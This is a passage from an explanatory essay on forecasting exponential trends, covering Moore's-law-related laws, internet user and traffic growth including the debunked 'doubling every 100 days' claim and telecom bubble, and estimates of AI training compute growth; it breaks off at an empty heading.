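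A defender of Kurzweil can reply that the acceleration doesn't depend on the boundaries. The power function and the double exponential use no segments, and Jurvetson's warning applies more directly to people who split the record, as Nordhaus did, than to those who fit one smooth curve. When Nagy and colleagues split it, they used a statistical procedure to choose the year of the break, and growth was faster after it. Kurzweil gave a similar answer to critics of his charts of historical milestones by plotting fifteen lists that other people had compiled, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which showed much the same acceleration. That answer is weaker, because everyone who compiles such a list tends to remember recent events in more detail.

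The defense accounts for past growth, but the law also has to predict future growth. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports that Kurzweil treats the trend as proof that the Singularity, a point at which technological progress becomes almost immeasurably fast, is inevitable. Four successful transitions between technologies can't prove that a fifth will happen on time. And if growth slows, a supporter can always say that the next paradigm is coming. To make the claim testable, the supporter would have to name the next technology, or at least say how long a slowdown must last before it counts against the law.

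### Growth at three levels

Sustaining exponential growth requires more than feedback between generations of computers. Chips, the systems built around them and the community of users also have to grow together, because the slowest to grow holds back the others.

Chips have the unusual advantage of being made of huge numbers of nearly identical parts, and twice as many parts can do twice as many steps. A car has no comparable part that engineers could double to make it go twice as far on a gallon of fuel.

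Faster chips help only if the rest of the computer keeps up, including its memory, wiring, cooling and software. Software became a tighter constraint once chip makers began adding processors instead of raising clock speeds. If a share p of a program has to run one step at a time, n processors speed it up by a factor of

1 / (p + (1 − p)/n)

This formula is Amdahl's law. When p is 10%, a hundred processors make the program only 9.2 times faster, and no number of processors can make it more than ten times faster.

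Programmers got around the limit by giving the machines bigger jobs. Suppose each of n processors works on its own portion of a growing pile of data, and a fraction p of the running time goes to steps that can't be divided. The amount of work done in the same time then rises by a factor of p + (1 − p)n, a result called Gustafson's law. If p is 0.1, a hundred processors do about 90 times as much work as one. Exponential growth in the whole system's performance therefore depends on people having ever larger problems that divide up well, such as searching the web and training neural networks.

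The number of users matters because sales to them pay for new chip factories. The cost of a factory has doubled about every four years, according to an observation called Rock's law (three by other estimates). If chip prices stay the same, sales have to grow at least as fast to cover the cost of the next factory. New technologies often spread exponentially at first, because each user introduces others to them. But the number of possible users is finite, so adoption follows an S-curve. Companies keep growing by moving to a new product before the old market is full, which is Kurzweil's succession of S-curves applied to customers.

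This account explains why exponential growth in computing is possible but fragile. It does not explain why the doubling time should be two years instead of five, or guarantee that a new market will appear when an old one fills up. It is mainly useful to forecasters as a list of places to look for the next constraint.

### What had slowed by 2026

Several trends related to Moore's law are named after people who studied or built the technology. Koomey's law concerns the number of computations per unit of energy. Jonathan Koomey found that this number doubled every 1.57 years from 1946 to 2009, a roughly trillion-fold improvement. Kryder's law concerns how densely magnetic disks store data, and Keck's law concerns how much data an optical fiber can carry.

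By October 2026, Koomey's law had "begun to flag", Kryder's law had slowed drastically and Keck's law was flattening, according to a summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) of *How far can we push computing?*, an article by Volkan Gurses in MIT Technology Review. The summary shows that the slowdown extends well beyond transistors, but it gives no growth rates, so a forecaster can't use it to correct a projection.

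Kurzweil's supporters could accept all this, because each of these laws describes one technology or a narrow group of them, and his theory predicts that each will level off. A slowdown in magnetic disks matters less if people store their data on something else. A better test is whether progress on the task itself, measured for example in calculations per dollar, has kept speeding up.

The acceleration apparently hasn't continued for AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that their performance per dollar doubled every 1.4 to 2.3 years between 2023 and 2025, while Kurzweil estimated that the doubling time for computing had already fallen to one year by 2001. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different machines and count different operations. Still, if the acceleration had continued, the doubling time should now be well under a year. The recent rate fits a constant exponential, or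 a slowdown, better than either of the accelerating curves.

Physical limits do not explain the slowdown. *Media Monitor* reports that computing speed is about 35 orders of magnitude below its theoretical limit. Energy efficiency is much closer to its limit. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer derived the minimum heat that erasing one bit of information must release, and today's chips use less than a million times that minimum, a gap of about 20 doublings. If chips returned to the old pace of Koomey's law now, they would reach the limit within about 31 years, so the trend would have to end by the late 2050s. Researchers are working on reversible logic, which could avoid this limit by computing without erasing bits.

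Koomey thinks computing can still improve through smaller switches and better software and system design, but he expects these gains to require new technology and changes in how companies organize themselves and make money. His processor database with MIT should make progress easier to track, and he says the team will soon extend it beyond CPUs and GPUs.

For now, companies are making up for slower improvement by buying more hardware, an approach MIT Technology Review's *The Download* (2026) calls "brute force". According to *Media Monitor*, six of the largest data-center operators were on track to spend more than $700 billion on computing infrastructure in 2026, about twice the record they set the year before. They were adding capacity faster than the grid could power it. They can keep raising their spending only as long as revenue or investors' money grows with it.

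## Internet users, traffic and revenue

In the 1990s, the number of internet users, the data they exchanged and the revenue of internet companies all grew exponentially. They diverged after 2000. The number of users began to approach the size of the population, revenue growth slowed about tenfold, and traffic at first kept doubling every year because each user could send more data.

### Users and the size of the population

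About 2 million Americans used the internet in 1990 and about 124 million in 2000, a factor of 62. Growth by the same factor by 2010 would have given 7.7 billion American users, more than the population of the world and about 25 times that of the United States.

Worldwide growth was even faster for a few years. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *The Emerging Digital Economy* (1998) put the number of users at 3 million in 1994 and 100 million in 1998, which is growth of 2.4× a year. The report cited experts who thought a billion people might be online by 2005, which required growth of only 39% a year. At the earlier rate, there would have been 46 billion users by then. The number did reach about a billion in 2005, so the experts did well to assume a sharp slowdown that wasn't yet visible in the data.

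The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, publishes the standard estimates of internet users. ITU (2026) estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, use the internet in 2026. That is about 3% more than in 2025, when 6.1 billion people, or 74%, used it.

An S-curve has a simple signature in such data. Take the odds of being online:

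odds = share online / share offline

If the share of people online follows an S-curve that levels off at 100%, the ratio of people online to people offline multiplies by the same factor every year, even as growth in the share slows. This ratio rose about 11%, from 2.85 (74/26) in 2025 to 3.17 (76/24) in 2026. If it keeps rising at that rate, 90% of people will be online in about ten years. But ITU rounds its shares to whole percentages, so the true increase could be anywhere from 5% to 17%, and reaching 90% could take six to twenty years.

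The share of people online worldwide hasn't followed a single S-curve with a ceiling of 100%. It rose from about 1.7% at the end of 1997 to 76%, which means the odds of being online grew by an average of about 20% a year, faster than they are growing now. One likely reason for the slowdown is that the world total combines countries at very different stages. In high-income countries 93% of people are online, compared with 32% in low-income countries, so more and more of the remaining growth has to come from places where fewer people can afford a connection.

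### How ITU estimates users

Household surveys are the best source on internet use, but they are expensive, few countries run them, and the results can take two years or more to appear. According to ITU (2025), its statisticians estimate missing values with a model that uses mobile broadband subscriptions, the price of internet service, national income per person and other indicators. They check the estimates against other surveys, such as the Gallup World Poll. For the current year they use "nowcasting", which predicts each country's figure from its own past growth and that of countries with similar levels of use.

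The newest point on the curve is therefore partly a projection of the earlier trend, so a forecaster can't treat it as independent evidence that the trend has continued. A sudden slowdown might not appear in the figures until new surveys come in.

ITU also revises its estimates for earlier years when better data arrive. In November 2025, ITU's *Global number of Internet users increases, but disparities deepen key digital divides* (2025) estimated 6.0 billion users for that year, and ITU has since raised the estimate to 6.1 billion. Comparing the new figure for 2026 with the old one for 2025 gives growth of 5% instead of 3%.

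Revisions of this size can be larger than small changes in growth. *Global number of Internet users increases, but the digital divide remains* (Odendaal, 2026) reported that growth rose slightly, from 2.9% in 2024 to 3.3% in 2025. The later revision changed the 2025 level by about 1.7%, four times the apparent rise in growth. Figures for groups of countries are even less reliable. The 2025 edition reported that 23% of people in low-income countries were online, and the 2026 edition reported 32%, too large a jump to plausibly be one year's growth. Forecasters should therefore take a whole series from one edition.

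### Hosts on two scales

Counts of computers connected to the internet show rapid growth over a longer period. A "host" is a computer with its own internet address. The counts up to 1997 in this table come from the Commerce Department's report, and the later ones come from a collection of internet statistics at Columbia University.

| July | Hosts (millions) | Added (millions a year) | Growth factor per year |
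|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 1.8 | – | – |
| 1994 | 3.2 | 1.4 | 1.81 |
| 1995 | 6.6 | 3.4 | 2.07 |
| 1996 | 12.9 | 6.2 | 1.94 |
| 1997 | 19.5 | 6.7 | 1.52 |
| 1999 | 56.2 | 18.3 | 1.70 |
| 2000 | 93.0 | 36.8 | 1.66 |
| 2001 | 125.9 | 32.8 | 1.35 |
| 2002 | 162.1 | 36.2 | 1.29 |

Internet hosts doubled regularly every year throughout the 1980s and 1990s, according to Coffman and Odlyzko (1999) in *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet*. On an ordinary chart that ends in 1996, this growth seems to begin suddenly, because the earlier values are too small to see. If the chart is ten centimeters tall, the point for 1993 is 1.4 centimeters above the axis, and with steady doubling the point for 1986 would be only a tenth of a millimeter above it. On a logarithmic scale, the years from 1993 to 1996 are three nearly equal steps on a line that had been climbing at about the same slope for a decade.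 By the mid-1990s, the numbers had become large enough for the public to notice.

The logarithmic scale also shows the subsequent slowdown more clearly. From 1999 to 2002, the internet gained between 33 and 37 million hosts every year, which looks like steady growth on an ordinary chart. But the annual growth factor fell from 1.66 to 1.29, so the line on a logarithmic chart bends clearly downward.

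Coffman and Odlyzko warn that host counts are unreliable, and the dip in 1997 may be partly an error. In an email that November, preserved at Columbia University, Vint Cerf, one of the internet's original designers, put host growth at 85% to 100% a year, well above the 52% in the table.

### Measuring traffic

Traffic, the amount of data that crosses the network, is harder to measure than the number of hosts. Until the end of 1994, the National Science Foundation funded the main US backbone (the long-distance links that join local networks) and published careful measurements of its traffic. Private companies then took over and mostly kept their figures secret.

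Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T Labs, pieced together an estimate for December 1997 in three ways:

- The public exchange points, where providers pass data to each other, carried about 1,200 terabytes a month (a terabyte is a trillion bytes). Coffman and Odlyzko guessed that half of all traffic stayed within one provider and that 40% of the rest went through private exchanges. The public points then carried 30% of the total, which made the total 4,000 terabytes.
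- The phone company MCI said it carried 170 terabytes a week. If that was 20% to 30% of all traffic, the total was between 2,500 and 3,700 terabytes a month.
- About 20 million home accounts, each online for 25 hours a month at 5,000 bits per second, would generate about 1,000 terabytes. Offices had more computers than homes, so the total had to be at least 2,000.

These estimates rest on guesses, but they agree to within a factor of two, which is precise enough to tell annual doubling from tenfold growth. Odlyzko's *Internet growth myths* gives the figures up to 2000, and his *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth* adds two more years.

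| December | US backbone traffic (terabytes a month) | Approximate growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 1991 | 2.0 | 100% |
| 1992 | 4.4 | 100% |
| 1993 | 8.3 | 100% |
| 1994 | 16.3 | 100% |
| 1995 | Unknown | 1,000% |
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,000% |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 100% |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 100% |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 100% |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 100% |
| 2001 | 40,000–70,000 | 100% |
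| 2002 | 80,000–140,000 | 100% |

Odlyzko's *Internet traffic growth* gives the growth rates up to 2000. By "100%" he means anything from 70% to 150%. His "1,000%" is also approximate, since traffic grew about 100-fold in two years, or tenfold a year, which is a doubling every 110 days. For those two years, traffic grew about as fast as the famous claim said.

Coffman and Odlyzko attribute the spurt to millions of new users and to web browsers, which filled pages with pictures that take far more data than text. Some of it may also be an artifact of measurement, because the 1994 figure covers only the government-funded backbone, whereas the 1996 figure covers all the commercial ones. Individual networks grew much less. Incoming traffic at Merit, a network in Michigan, rose less than sixfold between January 1995 and January 1997, and the Swiss academic network SWITCH grew about 2.5× a year,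 with no visible jump when the web arrived. But engineers who worked at large providers remember a sudden surge, so the spurt was probably real but smaller than 100-fold.

The spurt distorts any average that includes it. Ray Kurzweil's logarithmic chart *Internet Data Traffic, Bytes per Year* uses Odlyzko's estimates, and a straight line from its 1990 point to its 2000 point represents growth of about 2.8× a year. In eight of those ten years, traffic grew closer to 2×. Extending the ten-year average to 2002 gives about twice the traffic that Odlyzko estimated for that year.

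Not everyone accepted his figures. According to Caslon, Larry Roberts, who had led the development of the internet's predecessor, claimed in 2001 that traffic was growing fourfold a year and would continue at that rate through 2008. Cerf thought 80% to 100% a year was more likely. Even Roberts's rate, which is a doubling every six months, is slower than a doubling every 100 days.

Traffic could keep doubling after user growth slowed because it is a product:

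traffic = number of users × traffic per user

Coffman and Odlyzko noted that another 100-fold rise in users would require more people than live on Earth. They still saw no reason for traffic growth to slow in the next decade, because data use per person had no obvious limit. The University of Waterloo's traffic had roughly doubled every year for five years. Coffman and Odlyzko may have been too confident, since by 2002 Cerf expected growth as low as 40% for the following year.

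### "Doubling every 100 days"

The claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days came from UUNET, a large provider owned by the phone company WorldCom. Dreazen's Wall Street Journal article *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut* traces it to a 1997 paper in which the software company Inktomi quoted UUNET's chief scientist, Mike O'Dell. According to Coffman and Odlyzko, the paper used no data from after 1996, so its growth rate was already out of date.

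In April 1998, about a year after UUNET estimated that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, the Commerce Department repeated the estimate without new data. Page 8 of its report attributes the figure to UUNET, but the introduction states it as fact. AP then reported it with the attribution "the government said". A month later, The Newtown Bee's *Every 100 Days* (1998) noted that the doubling claim was what people remembered from the report.

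Executives kept repeating the claim for years. UUNET's chief operating officer said in September 2000 that internet usage had doubled every three months for five years. The chairman of the London Internet Exchange said traffic there doubled "every hundred days or so", but the exchange's own website showed it doubling about every 200 days.

Simple arithmetic would have exposed the error. Odlyzko calculated in *Internet growth* that if traffic had doubled every three months from the end of 1994, it would have grown 17-million-fold by the end of 2000. Even if 500 million people were online, each would have had to use about 1.5 million bits per second, day and night. Most had modems with a maximum speed of 28,000 bits per second and used them for less than an hour a day.

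Many engineers knew the claim was false but did not say so publicly. In 2010, Odlyzko asked members of a mailing list for network operators what they had believed at the time. In his summary, *off-topic* (2010), he reports that newcomers and people at small providers had tended to take the claim seriously, since their own traffic sometimes grew that fast. Veterans at large providers had dismissed it by the late 1990s. Some kept quiet out of loyalty to colleagues. Others found the claim useful because expansion plans got less scrutiny when demand seemed to be growing so fast.

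Odlyzko had seen this at AT&T, whose internet division was telling customers that traffic grew tenfold a year. In late 2000 he persuaded its managers that traffic was really about doubling each year. AT&T's own traffic was growing fourfold, so the company was gaining market share instead of losing it. Many people at the meeting seemed disappointed, since the story that AT&T was falling behind had helped them get money from headquarters.

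### One company's capacity and everyone's traffic

Odlyzko (2010) concluded that between 1997 and 2001, UUNET's executives were usually talking about the capacity of their own network, while the press and the public thought they meant the traffic of the whole internet. At a conference in 1998, the engineer Bob Lucky asked WorldCom's John Sidgmore about traffic and Sidgmore answered about capacity, but apparently neither man noticed.

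Capacity is the amount of data that links could carry if they were full. O'Dell measured it in OC12-miles, or miles of line that can carry 622 million bits per second. This number rises when a company installs faster links or extends its network to more distant cities, even if customers send no more data. O'Dell's slides showed 5,281 OC12-miles in mid-1997, 38,485 in mid-1998 and 268,794 in mid-1999. Capacity therefore grew about sevenfold a year, doubling about every 130 days, so the claim was nearly right for UUNET's capacity in those years.

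It could not have been true for much longer than that. UUNET's website implied a network of about 250,000 OC12-miles at the end of 2000. If capacity had grown eightfold every year since the end of 1994, the whole network would have started out about one mile long. (Odlyzko got an eighth of a mile, apparently because he counted seven years of growth instead of six.)

It isn't unusual for capacity to grow faster than traffic. On SWITCH's link to the United States, capacity grew 165% a year between 1996 and 2001 while traffic grew 88%, because cheaper links let the network run emptier and respond faster. Timing also added to the confusion. Suppliers couldn't keep up with the traffic spurt of 1995–96, so the matching spurt in capacity came in 1997 and 1998, just as the claim was spreading.

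Former UUNET staff have defended the company. Jessica Yu, quoted in Min (2010), recalled O'Dell's presentations and understood him to be describing UUNET's traffic. She argued that no provider could measure the whole internet and that it was unfair to assume he had misled people on purpose. Min recalled statistics on UUNET's exchanges with other networks that showed growth of 3.5× for roughly two years. Even if that was an annual rate, traffic took about 200 days to double. Lee (2010) suggested another origin for the claim. In early 1997, traffic jumped 70% in one quarter after engineers fixed faulty switches at two major exchange points.

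Cerf, by then a senior vice president at WorldCom, told the Wall Street Journal that the figure honestly described the demand the company saw from its customers. This defense is plausible for O'Dell's early statements, but it doesn't cover the chief operating officer's claim about "Internet usage" in September 2000, when traffic had been growing at the slower rate for more than three years. WorldCom also had ample opportunity to correct the misunderstanding, which made its industry look far more promising than it was.

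### The telecom bubble

More than a dozen companies built expensive fiber-optic networks in the late 1990s on the assumption that demand would explode. Odlyzko blames them for two mistakes. They greatly overestimated the growth of internet traffic, and they applied that rate to all communications. At the end of 1997, the internet accounted for only 10% of the bandwidth of US long-distance networks. Voice calls made up 45% and grew 10% a year, and private data lines and similar services made up the other 45% and grew 40% a year. Over four years, those rates imply that total demand grew by a factor of

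0.10 × 2⁴ + 0.45 × 1.4⁴ + 0.45 × 1.1⁴ ≈ 4

This matches Odlyzko's estimate of actual growth between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001. Over the same period, companies increased the length of fiber in the ground fivefold, and engineers enabled each fiber to carry 100 times as much data by sending many colors of light through it at once. Potential capacity therefore grew 500-fold.

The construction plans made sense if internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, because total demand would then have grown about 2,500-fold, more than even all that fiber could carry. But a company that forecast demand perfectly could still have overbuilt if it ignored the second curve, because better equipment on the existing fiber could have met the actual fourfold increase 25 times over.

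By 2002, according to Dreazen, US companies were using only 2.7% of the fiber they had installed. Bandwidth prices had fallen by an average of 65% in each of the previous two years, and most long-distance data carriers had filed for bankruptcy. TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003) attributes to Odlyzko an estimate that companies wasted $150 billion on unnecessary networks in America and another $50 billion elsewhere.

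It is uncertain how much of this the 100-day claim caused. Odlyzko calls the claim the myth that justified the other excesses of the dot-com era. Kevin Werbach, a former official at the Federal Communications Commission, objected that nobody had forced companies to build so many redundant networks. The claim gave investors a reason to pay for those networks. Contrary evidence was public from 1998, but people who stood to profit from a boom had little incentive to look for it.

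### Revenue before and after 2000

Internet companies' revenue also grew very quickly in the 1990s. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025), an Epoch AI essay, puts their worldwide revenue at less than $1 billion in 1990 and $800 billion in 2000, so it doubled about once a year. Another decade at that rate would have brought it to around $800 trillion in 2010, more than ten times the output of the world economy.

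Erdil estimates that internet revenue is still below $10 trillion a year. He counts at most two doublings since 2000 after inflation, compared with ten in the 1990s. The $10 trillion limit would allow nearly three, but either way growth slowed by a factor of about ten.

Erdil uses this history to argue against projecting AI revenue at its recent growth rate. He takes the revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, as the best single measure of the industry, and estimates that AI would have to earn about $20 trillion a year to replace all work that people can do remotely. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing exponentially, it would reach that level in seven or eight years. But since early 2023 its annualized revenue had grown by a constant amount, about $20 billion each quarter, and at that pace it would take centuries.

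Erdil chooses a middle assumption, that the growth rate falls by about 30% with every doubling. These delays compound. Suppose revenue needs seven doublings and the first takes a year. At a constant growth rate, all seven take seven years. If the growth rate falls by 30% each time, the second doubling takes 1.4 years, the third takes 2 and the seventh takes 8.5, for a total of 26 years. Erdil's own median estimate for the automation of remote work is about 20 years.

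The comparison shows that revenue can double annually for a decade and then slow abruptly, but one example can't show that AI revenue will do the same. Its dividing line also falls at the peak of a bubble, which makes growth look faster before 2000 and slower afterwards. The 30% figure is a judgment, though Erdil argues that any reasonable slowdown would lead to a forecast of several decades. He accepts that AI could eventually escape the pattern by speeding up the production of chips and everything else it needs, but he doesn't expect this until AI has automated much of the economy.

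## Estimates of the compute used to train AI models

Most AI companies keep their training compute secret, much as internet providers kept their traffic secret after 1994, so outsiders estimate it. The trend in these estimates is the one AI forecasters most often extend. Since 2018, estimates of how fast training compute grows have ranged from about 2× to nearly 12× a year. They differ mostly because researchers counted different models over different periods.

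### Two ways to estimate a training run

A language model is a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters that together predict the next piece of a text. In training, the model reads text as a series of word fragments called tokens, and a program keeps adjusting the parameters to improve the predictions. If a company reveals the size of the model and the amount of text, an outsider can count the arithmetic:

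training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. The model does one multiplication and one addition with each parameter to process the token, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3.2 × 10²³ operations. Many newer models use only some of their parameters on each token, so only those count toward the total.

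If the company reveals its hardware instead, the outsider can work from that:

training compute ≈ chips × running time × peak speed × utilization

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that they reach in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other.

In OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018), researchers used both methods on AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off much of the interest in deep learning in 2012. Its designers had trained it for five to six days on two graphics cards, each with a peak speed of 1.58 trillion operations a second. OpenAI assumed a utilization of 33%:

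2 × (1.58 × 10¹²) × 475,000 seconds × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10¹⁷

For the other method, they counted operations per image, because an image network uses the same parameters many times on each picture. AlexNet went through 1.2 million images 90 times, with 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps per image:

1.2 million × 90 × 0.75 billion × 6 ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁷

The hardware method and the operation count usually differ by more than this. For a 2016 system that searched for good network designs, the hardware method gave an estimate 40% higher than the count. OpenAI also had to guess the compute used to train a translation system that Google used in its products. The production version needed between 10 and 100 times as much compute as the published experiment, so OpenAI multiplied the experiment's compute by 32, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale. That guess alone could be wrong by a factor of three in either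 direction. OpenAI aimed for its estimates to be accurate within a factor of two to three overall.

An error of that size matters less for a trend than for a single model, because errors largely cancel when an analyst fits a line through dozens of points, unless most of the estimates are wrong in the same direction.

### OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling

OpenAI plotted well-known systems that had used a lot of compute for their time, starting with AlexNet. AlphaGo Zero, a program by the AI company DeepMind that taught itself the board game Go in 2017, used the most. It used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, an increase of about 18 doublings in little more than five years. The fitted doubling time was 3.4 months, or growth of 11.5× a year. If compute had doubled every two years, it would have grown about sixfold over those five years.

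Better chips contributed, but most of the growth came from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. Even the largest runs used hardware that cost only a few million dollars, so companies could afford much larger ones. OpenAI concluded that it would be a mistake to be confident the trend would stop soon. When it later added systems going back to 1959, it found that compute had doubled about every two years until 2012, roughly in line with Moore's law.

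The largest runs then almost stopped growing. GPT-3 came out about two and a half years after AlphaGo Zero and used 1.5 times as much compute, according to a 2021 analysis by Alex Lyzhov. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, GPT-3 would have used more than 500 times as much as AlphaGo Zero.

### Start dates and the choice of models

In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) collected estimates for 123 notable systems released since 1952, compared with 15 in OpenAI's original study. They found that compute had doubled every 5.7 months from 2012 to early 2022. For OpenAI's shorter period, their data gave a doubling time of 3.7 months. The two studies therefore mostly agreed on the years they both covered, and their overall estimates differed mainly because the later study included more recent years.

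Training compute doubled every 3.7 months before December 2017 and every 4.5 months afterwards, but only every 5.7 months over the whole period. The overall growth is slower because the second trend line starts 20 times lower than the first one ends. A few very large game-playing systems raised the end of the first line to about 10²¹ operations, while the second was fitted to a larger and more typical set of models.

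Sevilla and colleagues preferred to treat the biggest models as a separate trend. They argued that in late 2015 large companies began funding projects, such as AlphaGo, that used 10 to 100 times more compute than other models of the time. The compute used to train the biggest models then doubled every 9.9 months, while the compute for ordinary models kept growing at about the same rate as before. A single trend line fitted to both groups looks steep if the data end just after the jump.

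This explanation fits the years after 2017 better than one continuous trend does, but it depends on a judgment about which models belong in which group. The researchers picked out the large models by eye, then chose a statistical cutoff that reproduced their choice. Other cutoffs changed the results little, but the researchers said they were not confident in the distinction. The slower growth of the large models could be noise, since there were only 16 of them. Other possible causes included a chip shortage, the difficulty of running huge clusters, limited budgets and companies keeping their largest models secret.

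In 2024, Epoch AI repeated the analysis with three times as many estimates and a simpler definition of the frontier, the ten largest models at any time. Training compute at the frontier had grown 5.3× a year since 2010. With the old definition of large models, the same data gave 3.7× a year.

Epoch also found strong evidence that growth at the frontier had slowed around 2018, to 4.2× a year. It left out two versions of AlphaGo because including them reduced the recent rate to 3.3×. One plausible reason is that early deep-learning experiments were small compared with the computers already available, so researchers could scale them up quickly. Experiments beyond about 10²² operations needed large, purpose-built clusters.

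The training compute of language models grew 9.5× a year from 2017 to 2024. This rate includes a few years of catching up, because language models started far behind the largest systems in other fields. After they reached the frontier around 2020, the compute used to train the largest ones grew about 5× a year.

| Study | Models counted | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
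| OpenAI | Well-known, compute-heavy systems | 2012–2017 | 11.5× | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | All notable systems | 2012–2017 | 9.5× | 3.7 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | All notable systems | 2012–2022 | 4.3× | 5.7 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Large-scale systems | 2015–2022 | 2.3× | 9.9 months |
| Epoch AI | All notable systems | 2010–2024 | 4.1× | 5.9 months |
| Epoch AI | Ten largest systems | 2010–2024 | 5.3× | 5.0 months |
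| Epoch AI | Ten largest, without AlphaGo | 2018–2024 | 4.2× | 5.8 months |
| Epoch AI | Notable language models | 2017–2024 | 9.5× | 3.7 months |
| Epoch AI | Ten largest language models | 2020–2024 | 5.0× | 5.2 months |

Training compute would grow by a factor of 28 in four years at the lowest estimated rate, 2.3× a year, and by a factor of more than 17,000 at the highest, 11.5× a year. Most of the estimates that cover a long period or recent frontier models are much closer together, and Epoch recommended 4–5× a year as a summary.

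As a check, Epoch projected training compute from GPT-3 to March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Growth of 4–5× a year implied 1–3 × 10²⁵ operations for the largest model, and Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 was 2 × 10²⁵. This is a weak test because the data used to estimate the growth rate included GPT-4. A forecaster who had only the data from before GPT-3 would have found growth of 3.2× a year for notable models or 6.9× for the frontier, and would have projected between about 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ operations. GPT-4 also falls within that range, but the top of the range is almost nine times the bottom.

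### Compute, cost and chips in November 2026

In November 2026, Epoch AI gave a growth rate of 5× a year for the training compute of leading language models. This rate is based on models that were among the five largest when released. Using the ten largest instead makes almost no difference.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Measured since |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models | 5× | 2020 |
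| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 2024 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 2023 |

Epoch also estimates that the cost of training grows 3.5× a year. This fits the other figures, since multiplying growth in spending by growth in performance per dollar gives 3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2.

The agreement hides uneven progress in performance per dollar, which was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then about doubled. While it was flat, spending on a training run had to grow nearly 5× a year to keep compute on its trend. Once performance per dollar was doubling in a year, spending had to grow only 2.5× a year. A forecaster who treats the 49% average as a steady rate will be too optimistic between chip generations and too pessimistic just after a new one arrives.

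Cost estimates also depend on the period and on what they include. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) covered up to 45 models. Its summary, reproduced by Longterm Wiki, gives growth of 2.4× a year since 2016 in the cost of hardware and energy, with a 95% interval of 2.0× to 3.1×. The study spread the price of the chips over their useful life and counted only each run's share, which is much less than the price of the cluster a company has to buy for the run.

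Growth in the computing power of chips sold has slowed from about 6× a year in 2023, during the rush that followed ChatGPT. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant. They may only reflect a pause between chip generations, since Nvidia had not yet booked any sales of its next chip, Rubin, by the end of its July quarter. Individual suppliers can also affect the total. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the Google-designed chips that Broadcom ships doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. All these figures add up the chips' rated speeds, which Epoch AI cautions can differ from their speeds in use.

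If training runs grow 5× a year and chip sales only 2.5×, the share of the world's chips that a single run uses roughly doubles each year. There is still room for this growth. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, for all purposes. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, Epoch AI estimates. The 17 million H100-equivalents that Stanford HAI counted worldwide could do roughly 400 times as many in a year at 40% utilization. But companies need most of those chips to serve customers and run experiments, so training would run out of available chips well before it used all of them.

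### More chips, faster chips and longer runs

Companies can increase the compute in a training run by using more chips, faster chips or more time. Epoch AI measured all three for the largest models since 2018.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69× | 41% |
| Longer runs | 1.53× | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41× | 27% |

The shares are based on logarithms because the factors multiply. Multiplied together, the three factors give growth of 3.6× a year, less than the 4.2× Epoch found by measuring training compute directly in the same set of models. The gap exists mainly because Epoch doesn't know all three quantities for every model. For the models with complete data, the product grew 4.3× a year. Utilization may have added another 10% a year, but Epoch had utilization figures for only 22 models. When Epoch counted only the five largest models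 at any time instead of the ten largest, the share from additional chips rose to 48%.

The three sources have different limits. More chips require money and electricity, and faster chips depend on the industry's roadmap. Longer runs need no new equipment, but they delay the model's release.

They also tie up a company's chips while better technology arrives. Suppose a company wants to release a model on a certain date. If it starts earlier, it gets more training time but has to begin with older chips and training methods. Let r be the continuous rate at which chips and methods improve. The useful work in a run of length T years is then proportional to

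T × e^(−rT)

This is largest when T = 1/r. In an analysis of run lengths, Epoch AI assumed that algorithms improve 3× a year and hardware performance per dollar 1.35×, which gives

longest worthwhile run = 1 / (ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months

A company planning a longer run would get a better model on the same date by starting later. The limit on run length is sensitive to the pace of algorithmic progress, and would be 5.7 months if algorithms improved 6× a year, the top of Epoch's range.

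Epoch estimates that training runs for leading language models have grown 1.4× longer each year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 1.3× to 1.5×. (The 1.53× in the table comes from a different set of models and an earlier start date.) At that pace, they would reach the limit around May 2027. The 90% interval for that date is August 2025 to September 2029, so some companies may have reached the limit already.

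If runs stop getting longer and nothing else changes, the growth of training compute falls from 5× to about 3.6× a year. After four years, the largest run would be a little over a quarter of the size the old trend implies. The limit on run length isn't physical, and companies could make up the difference by buying chips faster or by spreading a run over several data centers. They may also be able to add new chips partway through a run, which would weaken the case for waiting. But a forecaster who extends the 5× trend past 2027 is assuming that some other source of growth will speed up.

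### Anthropic's disclosure

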